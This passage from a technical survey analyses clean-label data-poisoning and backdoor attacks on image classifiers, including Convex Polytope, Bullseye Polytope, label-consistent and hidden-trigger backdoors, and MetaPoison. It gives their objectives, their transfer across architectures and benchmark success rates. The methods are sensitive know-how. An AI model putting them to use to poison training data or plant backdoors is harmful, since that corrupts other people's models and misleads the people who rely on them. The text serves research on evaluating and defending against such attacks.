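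The guarantee has two conditions. The hull must contain the target in the victim's own feature space, and the victim must label every poison as the attacker wants. To approach the first condition without seeing the victim, the attack minimises the target's distance from the hull across all the surrogates:

$$\min_{\{x_j\},\{c^{(i)}\}}\;\frac12\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{\big\lVert\phi^{(i)}(t)-\sum_{j=1}^{k}c_j^{(i)}\phi^{(i)}(x_j)\big\rVert^2}{\lVert\phi^{(i)}(t)\rVert^2},$$

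with each poison kept within ε of its base picture. The weights $c^{(i)}$ may differ from surrogate to surrogate, so the target can sit near one poison in a ResNet and near another in a GoogLeNet. Each round first finds the best weights for the current poisons, then takes one gradient step on the poisons' pixels, and finally clips any change larger than ε.

For SENet18, ResNet50 and GoogLeNet, five poisons that each collide with the target would have to satisfy 5 × 3,584 = 17,920 equations with 15,360 pixel values. If the five poisons only have to surround the target, they share one set of 3,584 equations.

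### The geometry of a near miss

The target will rarely land exactly inside the hull in a network the attacker has never seen. Five points span at most four dimensions, and feature spaces have hundreds, so even a slight change in the features almost always moves the target off the hull. In practice, transfer depends on how far the target can be from the poisons, or from their hull, and still receive their label.

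Take a flat feature space with two poisons 2 units apart and a tolerance of 0.5. If the attack works only when the target lies within 0.5 of one of the poisons, the successful positions form two separate discs with a total area of

$$2\times\pi\times 0.5^2\approx 1.57.$$

If it works within 0.5 of the segment that joins them, the successful positions form a 2 × 1 rectangle with a half-disc at each end:

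$$2\times 1+\pi\times 0.5^2\approx 2.79.$$

The second region is about 1.8 times as large. This ratio grows with the number of dimensions, reaching almost 19 in 512 dimensions. Volume is only a rough guide to the chance of success, because a new network does not scatter the target evenly. The calculation also assumes that the tolerance is the same all along the segment, which may not be true if the victim mislabels one of the poisons.

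### Dropout as a cheap source of surrogates

As with evasion attacks, using more surrogates should help, but memory limits how many an attacker can use at once. Zhu and colleagues got around this limit with dropout, which switches off neurons at random. They trained their surrogates with dropout and left it on while designing the poisons, so each surrogate became a slightly different network at every step.

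In each round, the attack sets each affected neuron's output to zero with probability $p$ and multiplies the outputs of the others by $1/(1-p)$. At $p=0.25$, a neuron with an output of 3 gives 0 a quarter of the time and 4 the rest of the time, so its average stays at 3. This exponentially increases the number of possible networks without using more memory.

Their evidence for dropout is fairly thin, since they plotted the victims' loss during the attack for only one target. Dropout lowered that loss somewhat for feature collision and considerably for Convex Polytope. Dropout varies only which neurons are active and cannot turn a ResNet into a design without residual connections, so it imitates retraining more closely than it imitates a change of architecture.

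### Tests on frozen extractors

The experiments used CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes with 50,000 training pictures. Zhu and colleagues trained surrogates and victims on 48,000 of these. They then froze each victim's feature extractor and trained a new final layer on 500 other pictures, 50 per class. Five of the 50 ship pictures were poisons, which is 1% of the fine-tuning set and 10% of the ship class. The poisons were meant to make the victim label one particular frog picture as a ship, and the team repeated the attack with 50 different frogs.

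The attacker had 18 surrogates, three from each of six architectures: SENet18, ResNet50, ResNeXt29, DPN92, MobileNetV2 and GoogLeNet. The three models of each architecture differed in dropout rate. The victims were newly trained models of the same six architectures, plus a ResNet18 and a DenseNet121, which were architectures unknown to the attacker. DenseNet passes the output of each layer directly to many later ones.

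Feature collision did not succeed more than 50% of the time on any victim model. Convex Polytope succeeded nearly 50% of the time or more on most of them, including in tests where the attacker did not know the victim's architecture. *Bullseye Polytope* (Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues, 2020) put Convex Polytope's average advantage over feature collision at 20 percentage points.

This is evidence of transfer, though between fairly similar architectures. ResNet18 is a smaller relative of ResNet50, and SENet18 is essentially a ResNet18 with a mechanism added to reweight its channels. The victim models did not include VGG. The perturbation bound was also large, at 25.5/255. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) summarises the result as 50% success with 1% of the training data poisoned, but that 1% refers to the 500 fine-tuning images, not the 48,000 used to train the feature extractor.

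In those tests, surrogates and victims had learned from the same pictures. Zhu and colleagues also trained them on separate halves of the data, using 12 surrogates from four architectures. The attack still transferred somewhat, and it transferred better to large networks such as DPN92 and DenseNet121 than to small ones such as SENet18 and MobileNetV2. They suggest this is because large networks fit their training pictures more closely.

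Aghakhani and colleagues found success rates of 20–25% without shared training images. Convex Polytope had averaged 37% over the eight victims in a shortened run with shared images. The victims in the separate-data test also trained on half as many images, so the lack of overlap does not explain the whole drop. The drop is still large enough that a test with shared data will overstate an attack's success, whatever the victim's architecture.

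### When the victim updates every layer

In end-to-end fine-tuning, the victim instead updates all the layers of a pretrained network, so the features shift and the proposition no longer applies.

Shafahi and colleagues had already seen the effect in a small version of AlexNet. They made a single poisoned frog image whose features closely matched an airplane's, then retrained the whole network. The decision boundary barely moved. Instead, training corrected the flaw that the poison exploited by changing the early layers so that the frog's features returned to those of the other frogs, while the airplane's stayed where they were.

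Their remedy was to make about 50 poisons from different base pictures and blend a faint copy of the target, at 30% opacity, into each one. The network then had trouble separating the poisons from the target, so training moved the target along with them in feature space. This worked in about 60% of attempts to get a bird classified as a dog. The blended copy adds pixel-level similarity that any network might detect, so it could plausibly help transfer, but the test used only the attacker's own pretrained network. The blended target is also sometimes visible, which makes it harder to call the poisons clean-label.

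Convex Polytope had the same difficulty. Zhu and colleagues designed poisons on 12 surrogates (three each from SENet18, ResNet50, ResNeXt29 and DPN92), using only the features of the last layer before the classifier. Almost every attack failed. The success rate was zero on ResNet50, whose architecture was among the surrogates, and highest on ResNet18, whose architecture was not. Zhu and colleagues think that networks that generalise better can distinguish the poisons from the target after training, which would explain why the smaller ResNet was easier to attack.

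They then asked for a surrounding hull at several depths of each network:

$$\min\;\sum_{l=1}^{n}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{\big\lVert\phi_{1:l}^{(i)}(t)-\sum_{j}c_{l,j}^{(i)}\,\phi_{1:l}^{(i)}(x_j)\big\rVert^2}{\lVert\phi_{1:l}^{(i)}(t)\rVert^2},$$

where $\phi_{1:l}$ stands for the features after the first $l$ blocks of layers. Features from shallower blocks separate the classes less well, so the target is easier to detach from its own class there. Each truncated network also acts as another, simpler surrogate. With this change, success rose above 60% on all four architectures that the attacker had used as surrogates.

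GoogLeNet, which was not among the surrogates this time, remained very hard to attack. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to its greater difference from the surrogates. All four surrogate designs have residual connections, and the other unknown victims also have shortcuts of some kind, but GoogLeNet has none and runs filters of several sizes in parallel. This result is the clearest sign in these experiments that architecture itself can block transfer, but because it comes from a single network, the missing shortcuts are only one possible cause.

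### Moving the target to the centre

Aghakhani and colleagues noticed that Convex Polytope's loss reaches zero as soon as the target enters the hull, so nothing pushes the target further in. The target tends to end up near the edge, where a small change in features can move it back outside.

Suppose two poisons lie on a line at −1 and 1, with the same tolerance of 0.5 as before. One attack leaves the target at 0.95 and another leaves it at 0. If the victim's features shift the target 0.7 to the right, the first target lands at 1.65, which is 0.65 past the nearest poison and outside the tolerance. The second lands at 0.7, still between the poisons. But centring protects only against shifts along the hull, because a shift at right angles to it moves both targets equally far away.

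Their attack, Bullseye Polytope, fixes all the weights at $1/k$:

$$\min_{\{x_j\}}\;\frac12\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{\big\lVert\phi^{(i)}(t)-\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}\phi^{(i)}(x_j)\big\rVert^2}{\lVert\phi^{(i)}(t)\rVert^2}.$$

The average of the poisons now has to match the target. Zhu and colleagues had described feature collision on an ensemble as the equal-weight case of their own objective. Aghakhani and colleagues corrected this. Feature collision is much stricter because it requires every poison to match the target separately.

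To check whether any gain came from centring rather than just from fixing the weights, they compared equal weights with nine sets of fixed, unequal weights. More even weights generally gave higher success, most clearly against unknown architectures. The weights in Convex Polytope were quite uneven, with an average entropy of about 1.70 bits against a maximum of 2.32 for five poisons. This is roughly the entropy of three equally weighted poisons, with the other two contributing little.

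They also gave a theoretical argument for equal weights. A classifier trained on shuffled data does not depend on the order of the poisons, and a known theorem shows that any such function can be written in terms of an average of some features of the set. They acknowledged that these need not be the features the extractor computes, so the argument supports equal weights but does not prove that they are best.

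Fixed weights make the attack much faster because they remove the slowest step. With frozen extractors, 4,000 rounds took 47 minutes on a graphics processor, compared with 1,002 minutes for Convex Polytope. Equal weights also made the loss noisier under dropout, so Aghakhani and colleagues added a version that averages features over three random dropout draws per round. The table gives its advantage over Convex Polytope, averaged over eight victims.

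| Victim's training | Gain in success rate | Time, Bullseye with three draws | Time, Convex Polytope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final layer only | 7.44 points | 88 minutes | 1,002 minutes |
| All layers | 26.75 points | 98 minutes | 1,180 minutes |

When the victim updated all its layers, about 18 of the 26.75 points came from centring and the rest from the extra dropout draws. The gain was about 24 points on MobileNetV2, ResNet18 and DenseNet121, three of the unknown architectures. Neither attack transferred to GoogLeNet.

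Adding poisons helped more than enlarging the perturbations. With frozen extractors and 800 rounds, Bullseye Polytope succeeded 42.5% of the time with five poisons and 57.75% with ten. With five poisons, raising ε from about 13/255 to 76/255 increased the success rate only from 40% to 43%. Aghakhani and colleagues found that most failures occurred when the fine-tuning set contained clean images very close to the target, which kept the target in its true class. In many of those cases, the victim also misclassified some of the poisons. On average, the victims assigned the intended label to only 84% of the five poisons, so the proposition's second condition often failed too.

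### Retraining, architecture and the number of surrogates

In all these tests, the attacker had a varied ensemble. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) gave the attacker only one ResNet-18 and a tighter perturbation bound of 8/255. The fine-tuning set of 2,500 images included 25 poisons (1% of the set and 10% of one class), and the victims again kept their feature extractors frozen. Aghakhani and colleagues reused the poisons against other networks, including a ResNet-18 with new weights, which separates the effect of retraining from that of architecture. The table shows success rates in percent.

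| Attack | The surrogate itself | ResNet-18, new weights | ResNet-34 | ResNet-50 | VGG11 | MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 7 | 7 |
| Convex Polytope | 33 | 7 | 5 | 4 | 8 | 7 |
| Bullseye Polytope | 85 | 10 | 8 | 6 | 9 | 7 |

Nearly all the loss occurs between the first two columns of numbers. Bullseye Polytope's success rate fell 75 percentage points with new weights alone, and at most 4 more with a new architecture. Each rate is based on about 100 attempts, so a difference of 4 points or less could be chance. Centring also did little for transfer here, adding 52 points on the known extractor but only 3 on the retrained one.

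In another test by Schwarzschild and colleagues, with 50 poisons among the 2,500 pictures, the number of surrogates mattered more than the choice of attack. Designing the poisons on several architectures instead of one raised success on victims other than the original surrogate from 7% to 19.5% for feature collision and from 8% to 22% for Convex Polytope. With 250 poisons, as many pictures as a whole class contains, the ensemble version of feature collision reached 69%, compared with 37% for Convex Polytope. The ranking of the two attacks that Zhu and colleagues found with five poisons therefore does not hold at every poison budget. Schwarzschild and colleagues describe the ensemble only as several architectures, so some of the gain may come from victims whose architectures it included.

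Zheng and Li similarly object in *First-Order Efficient General-Purpose Clean-Label Data Poisoning* that Convex Polytope's transfer depends heavily on having several architectures in the ensemble. They add that its poisons must come from the class the attacker wants the victim to predict, which rules out some goals, such as having a picture misclassified without choosing the wrong class in advance. Their claim that surrogate and victim must have the same number of features seems mistaken, because the poison is an ordinary picture that any network can process, and the surrogates of Zhu and colleagues already had different numbers of features.

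The choice of target also affects the success rate, even when the attacker knows the feature extractor. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared pictures that clean models classify correctly throughout training with pictures they classify inconsistently. Feature collision succeeded on 1.2% of the consistently classified pictures and 28.4% of the others. Bullseye Polytope succeeded on 49.8% and 94.7%, respectively. They left out Convex Polytope because a single attack took more than an hour, compared with 100 seconds for Bullseye Polytope. These gaps between targets can easily exceed the difference between two architectures, so success rates are comparable only when the experiments use the same targets. The early transfer tests mostly tried to get frogs classified as ships. When Aghakhani and colleagues tried all 90 pairs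 of classes, the average success rate was 41%, compared with 47% for the frog-ship pair.

Researchers still use these attacks, mostly in the setting where they are strongest. *SAGE* (2026) tests a method for cleaning poisoned training sets against feature collision and Bullseye Polytope, and assumes that the attacker knows the pretrained extractor. The attacks are much weaker without a pretrained extractor to target, and all three succeeded less than 3% of the time on CIFAR-10 when the victim trained from scratch.

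## The first clean-label backdoors and the benchmark that tested them, 2018 to 2020

Unlike a targeted poison, a backdoor has to work on images the attacker has never seen. In 2018 and 2019, researchers proposed two ways to create backdoors using correctly labeled images. Both use a surrogate model, but for different purposes, so they fail in different ways when the surrogate is a poor match for the victim's model.

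### Making the target class harder to learn

In *Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks* (2018), Turner, Tsipras and Mądry first tested how easily a person could find dirty-label poisons. They hid 100 mislabelled pictures, each containing a trigger, among CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures. They then trained a classifier on 1,024 clean pictures and used it to rank the whole training set by the probability it gave to each picture's label. The 300 lowest-ranked pictures included more than 20 of the poisons, all with visibly wrong labels.

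Their own attack, now usually called the label-consistent attack, alters only pictures of the target class. The attacker perturbs each picture to raise the loss of a separately trained surrogate, as described earlier, and then adds the trigger, the same black-and-white square patch that dirty-label attacks use. If the perturbation lowers the victim's probability for "bird" from 0.99 to 0.2, the gradient of the loss with respect to the "bird" logit goes from −0.01 to −0.8, and linking the patch to "bird" now lowers the loss on every such picture. The attacker needs the surrogate only for the perturbation, not for the trigger.

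In the 2019 version of their work, Turner and colleagues checked whether victim networks come to depend on the patch. They tracked the loss on 300 poisoned car images throughout training. With the patch, the loss was about as low as on clean images, and often lower. When the patch was removed, the loss stayed high until the end of training, so the network never learned to recognise those cars by their own features.

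They limited each perturbation to a total length (L2 norm) of 300, or about 5 out of 255 per colour value if spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 picture. With only 75 poisons (1.5% of the target class and 0.15% of the whole set), the attack succeeded more than half the time for half of the ten classes. The plain patch on correctly labelled pictures had no effect with fewer than 300 poisons.

The surrogate was an adversarially trained network, meaning one trained on perturbed images to make it resistant to them. Large perturbations against such a network tend to look like parts of another class, even to a person. An ordinary surrogate did about as well when the perturbations had a length of 300, but the two kinds of surrogate gave very different results at 600.

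Turner and colleagues also tried three ways of making pictures harder to classify that need no surrogate classifier. One uses a generative network, which produces pictures from short lists of numbers, to shift a picture of a bird part of the way towards another class. Another blends the pixels of two pictures, and a third adds random noise. The generative method and pixel blending both worked better than the plain patch but worse than adversarial perturbations. Random noise helped in small amounts but ruined the attack in large amounts.

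Their explanation is that a blurred or noisy image of a bird has few features left, so even a weak link between the patch and "bird" is enough to classify it. At test time the patch is on a clear photograph of a dog, and a weak link can't outweigh the dog's features. An adversarially perturbed image of a bird contains features of some other class, so the network has to learn a link strong enough to outweigh them. If this is right, the features that mislead the surrogate must also mislead the victim for the attack to work.

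Turner and colleagues found that a patch in one corner almost stopped working when the victim cropped and flipped its training pictures. Repeating the patch in all four corners solved the problem. The attack then succeeded more than 80% of the time for the frog class with 6% of that class poisoned (0.6% of the whole training set). A fainter patch that changed pixels by only 16 out of 255 still worked with 300 or more poisoned pictures. Turner and colleagues could also train the victim on the faint patch and show it the full-strength one at test time, which succeeded almost always wherever the faint patch succeeded more than 20% of the time.

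They also ran one test across architectures. The victim was a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. For the surrogate, they chose a VGG-style network as perhaps the least similar design. They trained it on 50,000 pictures from CINIC-10, which has the same ten classes and consists largely of shrunken ImageNet photographs. The attack became weaker but still clearly beat the plain patch and pixel blending. Because the architecture and the data changed together, the test cannot separate their effects.

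### Hiding the trigger in feature space

At full strength, a label-consistent poison shows its trigger to anyone who opens the file. Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2019), in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, kept the trigger out of the training data altogether. They adapted feature collision, in which a poison shares its features with the picture under attack. Here the poison looks like a bird but has nearly the same features as a dog with the trigger:

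$$\min_{z}\;\lVert \phi(z)-\phi(\tilde s)\rVert_2^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert z-t\rVert_\infty<\varepsilon.$$

Here $t$ is an ordinary bird photograph, $\tilde s$ is a dog photograph with the trigger pasted on, and $\phi$ is the feature extractor.

A single collision would cover only one dog with the trigger in one place. To cover new dogs and new positions, Saha and colleagues optimise 100 poisons together. In every round they

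- draw 100 random dog pictures and paste the trigger on each at a random position;
- pair each poison with the nearest remaining triggered dog in feature space, using each dog once;
- move every poison a step towards its partner's features, and clip any pixel change that exceeds ε.

After thousands of rounds with changing pairings, the poisons lie near the whole cluster of triggered dog images. The victim, who has never seen the trigger, then trains a final layer on these poisons with the label "bird", and the decision boundary moves so that much of the cluster ends up on the bird side.

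In the main experiment, Saha and colleagues took an AlexNet pretrained on ImageNet and trained only its last layer to tell two ImageNet classes apart. They added 100 poisons, made with ε = 16/255, to 800 clean pictures of the target class, so poisons made up 11% of that class and 6% of the training set. The trigger covered less than 2% of the picture. Averaged over ten pairs of classes, accuracy on triggered pictures fell from 99% to 44%, while accuracy on clean pictures stayed at 98%. With only two classes, every error on a triggered picture is a success for the attacker, so the attack success rate was 56%. The BadNets patch with wrong labels reached at most 58% in the same setting.

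The size of the trigger mattered far more than ε. Raising ε from 8/255 to 32/255 increased the success rate only from 54% to 58%, but enlarging the trigger from 15 to 60 pixels a side increased it from 37% to 88%. The attack also worked better on a single source class than on all of them. With 20 classes and 400 poisons, it succeeded on 69% of triggered images from one chosen class, and on 31% when the images could come from any other class.

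In all of these experiments, Saha and colleagues used the victim's own feature extractor as the surrogate and did not test a different architecture. Their closest test varied how many layers the victim retrained. They designed poisons using features from the last convolutional layer, and the victim then retrained either the final layer alone or all three layers above the convolutions, starting from random weights. Attack success fell from 50% with one retrained layer to 35% with three. The convolutional layers stayed frozen in both cases, so the poisons still matched the victim's features at the layer for which they were designed.

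A wrong surrogate should therefore weaken the two attacks differently. If a label-consistent perturbation has no effect on the victim, the attacker still has a plain patch on correctly labelled pictures, which works a little if there are many such pictures. A hidden-trigger poison contains no patch. If the victim's features differ from the surrogate's, the poison is only a slightly noisy, correctly labelled picture of a bird, and nothing in the training set connects the trigger with birds.

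### The original results, with one thing changed at a time

These success rates came from experiments that had little in common, so Schwarzschild and colleagues rebuilt the original settings of four attacks in one framework, using CIFAR-10 throughout. They measured most of their success rates over 100 trials with randomly chosen classes and images. Each trial tested one target image, with the trigger added for backdoor attacks. The standard error of each rate is up to 5 percentage points, so a difference of less than about 10 points between two rates may be due to chance.

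| Attack | Poisons | Surrogate | Victim | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 50 | Small AlexNet | The same network, all layers updated | 92% |
| Convex Polytope | 5 among 500 pictures | ResNet-18 | The same network, last layer only | 88% |
| Label-consistent | 500 among 50,000 | Adversarially trained ResNet-18 | Narrow ResNet, trained from scratch | 86% |
| Hidden-trigger | 800 among 50,000 | Modified AlexNet | The same network, last layer only | 69% |

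Only the label-consistent attack was tested on a victim model with new weights and a different architecture. The other three attacks used the victim's exact pretrained network, which was fine-tuned on images from the same dataset it was originally trained on.

Schwarzschild and colleagues then changed these settings one component at a time. The next table gives the resulting success rates in percent.

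| Change | Feature collision | Convex Polytope | Label-consistent | Hidden-trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92 | 88 | 86 | 69 |
| Augmentation, Adam optimiser | 42 | 37 | – | – |
| Augmentation, SGD optimiser | 51 | 12 | 1 | 11 |
| ResNet-18 as victim | 4 | 88 | 80 | 18 |
| ε = 8/255 | 7 | 80 | 10 | 59 |
| Feature extractor pretrained on other data | 16 | 100 | 2 | 25 |
| Same poisons, unknown architecture | 4 | 16 | 86 | 2 |

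(The 88% for a ResNet-18 victim and the 86% for an unknown architecture repeat the baselines, because those settings already met the condition. The two augmentation rows also include normalisation, a standard rescaling of pixel values.)

Augmentation greatly weakened all four attacks. The label-consistent attack fell from 86% to 1%, probably because this version used a single 3 × 3 patch in one corner. Turner and colleagues had already seen such a patch fail under cropping and flipping, and had fixed the problem by using all four corners. The drop is therefore weak evidence about the perturbation or the surrogate.

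The evidence on how the optimiser affects poisoning is mixed. SGD uses one step size for all weights, while Adam adapts the step for each weight. Schwarzschild and colleagues conclude that networks trained with SGD are much harder to poison. Their results for Convex Polytope support this, with a success rate of 12% with SGD and 37% with Adam, but feature collision succeeded slightly more often with SGD.

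In the table, the hidden-trigger attack scored 69% on AlexNet and 2% when Schwarzschild and colleagues reused the AlexNet poisons on a ResNet-18. With a ResNet-18 victim in the otherwise original setting, it scored 18%, presumably with poisons made on the ResNet-18 itself, since the figure differs from the 2%. If so, 51 of the 67 lost points reflect a harder victim, and only 16 reflect the mismatch between surrogate and victim. The mismatch had no measurable effect on feature collision, because that attack already scored only 4% on a ResNet-18 without it.

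The label-consistent attack shows no transfer loss here. It scored 80% on a ResNet-18, the surrogate's architecture, and 86% on the narrow ResNet, a difference that chance could easily explain. The two networks are closely related, though, so this is an easy test of transfer.

Tightening ε from 16/255 to 8/255 cut the label-consistent attack's success rate from 86% to 10%. The bound applied to the finished poison, including the patch, so halving ε weakened the perturbation and also halved the patch's strength in the training images. At 8/255, the patch was half as strong as the faintest one Turner and colleagues had used. The hidden-trigger attack lost 10 points, but the paper is inconsistent about whether its baseline used 16/255 or 8/255, so that figure deserves less weight.

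Small changes to the trigger had effects as large as any of these. Enlarging the patch from 3 × 3 to 8 × 8 pixels raised the label-consistent attack's success rate from 86% to 100%, and shrinking it from 8 × 8 to 3 × 3 lowered the hidden-trigger attack's from 69% to 20%. When Schwarzschild and colleagues replaced the label-consistent attack's black-and-white square with the hidden-trigger attack's coloured one, success fell from 86% to 2%. An experimenter who changed the architecture and the patch together could easily attribute the result to the wrong one.

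The size of the dataset also mattered, even when poisons were always 1% of it. The label-consistent attack scored 4% with 200 poisons among 20,000 pictures, 30% with 300 among 30,000, 68% with 400 among 40,000 and 92% with 500 among 50,000. Convex Polytope fell from 100% with 5 poisons among 500 pictures to 26% with 500 among 50,000. Comparing two attacks therefore requires the dataset size as well as the poison percentage, and a researcher who tests on a small sample may rank them wrongly.

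### The standard tests

Schwarzschild and colleagues used these findings to set common rules for all attacks, keeping the single ResNet-18 surrogate and the 8/255 bound from their fine-tuning test. Backdoor attacks could use any 5 × 5 patch, and the victim models were trained with data augmentation and SGD.

In that fine-tuning test, the two backdoors did even worse than the feature-collision attacks. The label-consistent attack succeeded 5% of the time when the attacker had the victim's exact extractor and 6.5% of the time on the unknown architectures, VGG11 and MobileNetV2. The hidden-trigger attack succeeded 10% and 9.5% of the time. Success rates on the known extractor did not increase when the number of poisons rose from 25 to 250 (1% for label-consistent, 10% for hidden-trigger), so the low rates were evidently not due to too few poisons.

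In the other test, the victim trains from scratch on all 50,000 pictures, including 500 poisons (1% of the set and 10% of one class). The table shows success rates in percent.

| Attack | ResNet-18 (the surrogate's architecture) | MobileNetV2 | VGG11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Convex Polytope | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Bullseye Polytope | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Label-consistent | 0 | 1 | 2 |
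| Hidden-trigger | 0 | 4 | 1 |

None of these numbers is clearly different from the others. Four successes in 100 trials are compatible with a true rate from 1% to 10%, and zero successes are compatible with a true rate of up to about 4%. Even an unpoisoned network would occasionally misclassify a patched image as the target class.

The attacks fail as badly on the surrogate's own architecture, in the first column, as on the architectures in the last two. The low success rates in the last two columns are therefore not evidence that the attacks fail to transfer between architectures. The cause is instead the victim's training from scratch, its augmentation, the tight ε or the faint trigger. When these changes were tested one at a time on the label-consistent attack, augmentation alone or the lower ε alone was almost enough to defeat it.

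*Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) proposed a gradient-matching method that succeeded far more often under the same rules. An attack that fails on CIFAR-10 can also still succeed on another dataset. On TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, Bullseye Polytope succeeded 44% of the time against a VGG16 trained from scratch when the surrogate was also a VGG16. The two backdoor attacks each failed in all 25 trials on that dataset.

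### A test in which the attack works to begin with

Measuring how much a change of architecture weakens an attack requires a setting where the attack succeeds on the surrogate's own architecture. The 2023 work on clean-label triggers by Zhu and colleagues provides one. They made label-consistent poisons on a VGG-16 and trained two victims on the poisoned CIFAR-10 data. The attack success rate was 86.99% on a new VGG-16 and 65.78% on a ResNet-18.

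In this comparison, unlike many in the field, both victims learned their own weights from the poisoned data, so new weights alone do not explain the 21-point fall. Zhu and colleagues attribute it to the perturbations, which depend on the model that produced them.

That is plausible, but the study used one surrogate and two victims, so the ResNet-18 may have been harder to backdoor whatever the surrogate. Zhu and colleagues' results for WaNet support this explanation. WaNet is a dirty-label attack whose trigger is a slight warping of the picture, and it needs no surrogate to make its poisons. Its success rate fell from 72% on the VGG-16 to 29% on the ResNet-18 for a set of faces, and from 76% to 41% for a subset of ImageNet. Both drops are larger than 21 points, and a mismatch between surrogate and victim cannot have caused either.

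The experiment did not test poisons made on a ResNet-18 against the same two victims. If success depends on matching architectures, the ResNet-18 should then become the easier victim, or at least close most of the gap. If the VGG-16 stayed ahead by 20 points, the original drop would reflect a difference between the victims. Several runs for each pairing of source and victim would also help, because success rates vary so much with the class and the random start.

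The setting also favored the attacker. Zhu and colleagues poisoned 8% of the dataset, or 4,000 pictures. All of these came from the target class, which had 5,000 pictures, so 80% of that class was poisoned. To estimate how much of a class a real attacker might control, Schwarzschild and colleagues searched Google Images for each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and counted the sources of the first 100 results. The largest source supplied between 5 and 14 pictures, depending on the class. In a 1,000-class dataset such as ImageNet, an attacker who controlled 10% of one class would control only 0.01% of the whole set.

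The benchmark's 0% and the 87% from 2023 are results for the same attack on the same dataset, both measured on models with the surrogate's architecture. Differences in the set-ups explain much of the gap.

| | Benchmark, training from scratch | VGG-16 test of 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Poisons | 500 (1% of the set, 10% of the class) | 4,000 (8% of the set, 80% of the class) |
| Patch in the training pictures | 5 × 5 pixels, changed by at most 8/255 | 3 × 3 pixels, transparency 0.2 |
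| ε for the perturbation | 8/255 | Not given |
| Surrogate | ResNet-18 | VGG-16 |
| Success on the surrogate's architecture | 0% | 87% |
| Success on other architectures | 1–2% | 66% |

The 2023 victim model trained on eight times as many poisons, and the patch was clearly visible in each one. A transparency of 0.2 should mean that the patch is 80% opaque, which can change a pixel by up to 204 out of 255. Even if it means 20% opaque, the change can reach 51, more than six times the benchmark's limit.

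A large poisoning budget is not always enough. Zhu and colleagues also ran the label-consistent attack on their face and ImageNet subsets, with ε = 8/255 and again with 80% of the target class poisoned. The trigger was a square in each of the four corners, together covering 0.9% of the picture, the same share as the single patch on CIFAR-10. The attack scored under 5% on the faces and under 1% on ImageNet, with almost identical results on VGG-16 and ResNet-18. Possible causes include the tight ε and the larger, more varied pictures. The attack again barely worked on either network, so the matching scores are not evidence of good transfer.

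### The open problem of December 2020

Goldblum and colleagues published their survey of dataset security in December 2020. They listed "architecture-agnostic clean-label attacks" among the open problems for backdoors, because existing clean-label backdoors work best when the attacker has a surrogate that closely reflects the victim's architecture. The nine authors knew the evidence first-hand, since they included two of the three people behind the label-consistent attack and three of the five behind the benchmark.

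The survey cited three attacks in support of its claim: the label-consistent attack, the hidden-trigger attack and an attack on text. At the time, there was little direct evidence for the claim from the two image attacks. Turner and colleagues had found that the label-consistent attack weakened with a VGG-style surrogate, but the training data also differed. Saha and colleagues had tested the hidden-trigger attack on only one architecture, and in the benchmark it lost most of its success on a ResNet-18 even without an architecture mismatch. The claim fits how both attacks work, since each computes its perturbations from one network's weights, but nobody had yet measured how much changing only the architecture mattered.

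Goldblum and colleagues proposed borrowing from two neighbouring fields. One is research on evasion attacks, which had produced perturbations that fool many different finished models. The other is targeted clean-label poisoning, where attackers had begun to design their poisons on an ensemble. For the label-consistent attack, the change would be simple. Instead of raising the loss of one surrogate, the attacker would raise the average loss of $m$ surrogates with different architectures:

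$$x_{\text{adv}}=\arg\max_{\lVert x'-x\rVert_p\le\varepsilon}\;\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}L_i(x',y,\theta_i).$$

If several dissimilar networks fail to recognise a bird image, another network is more likely to fail too. The hidden-trigger attack would benefit less easily from multiple surrogates, because each poison would have to match the features of triggered dogs in all of them at once. The same requirement had already made ensemble feature collision difficult.

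The survey also lists robustness to the victim's training settings as an open problem for targeted poisoning, but not for backdoors. The benchmark suggests that it is an open problem for both. Random cropping can remove a corner patch, and adding architectures to an ensemble does not prevent this. Augmentation lowered the label-consistent attack's success rate by 85 points, four times the drop between the VGG-16 and the ResNet-18.

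## Poisons that imitate a training gradient, 2020 to 2021

Feature collision and its successors depend on a feature extractor that hardly changes, so they usually fail when the victim model is trained from scratch. In 2020, largely the same group of researchers produced two attacks that can work in that setting. Both still use correctly labelled poisons to target one chosen image, but they choose the perturbations for their effect on the victim's weight updates rather than to place the poisons at a particular point in feature space.

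### MetaPoison: simulating two steps of training

The back-gradient attack of 2017 simulated a training run and then worked backwards through it. Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020), in *MetaPoison*, kept this idea but simulated only two steps, although training their networks in full takes roughly 100,000. Starting from a surrogate with weights $\theta_0$, the attack computes

$$\begin{aligned}\theta_1&=\theta_0-\alpha\nabla_\theta L_{\text{train}}(X_c\cup X_p;\theta_0)\\ \theta_2&=\theta_1-\alpha\nabla_\theta L_{\text{train}}(X_c\cup X_p;\theta_1)\\ X_p&\leftarrow X_p-\beta\,\nabla_{X_p}L_{\text{adv}}(x_t,y_{\text{adv}};\theta_2).\end{aligned}$$

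$X_c$ is the set of clean images, $X_p$ the set of poisons, $\alpha$ the training step size and $\beta$ the attacker's step size. The first two lines are ordinary training steps on the mixed data. In the third line, the attacker computes how each poison pixel affects the loss two steps later on the target $x_t$ with the false label $y_{\text{adv}}$, and changes the pixels to lower that loss.

Poisons made on a single surrogate became fitted to that network's current weights and were ineffective against newly trained networks. Huang and colleagues therefore used 24 surrogates at different stages of training, from freshly initialised to nearly 24 passes through the data, and averaged the loss over all of them. After every change to the poisons, each surrogate trained for one more pass, and any that had finished its training started again from new random weights. MetaPoison thus covers many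 stages of training, but follows a poison's influence for only two training steps at each stage.

The success rate rose with the number of surrogates and levelled off at around 24. One simulated step was too few, but two to nine steps worked about equally well. Restarting the surrogates from new weights raised success from 51% to 60%. If each figure comes from 100 victim runs, chance could easily produce a nine-point difference, although Huang and colleagues call the gain significant.

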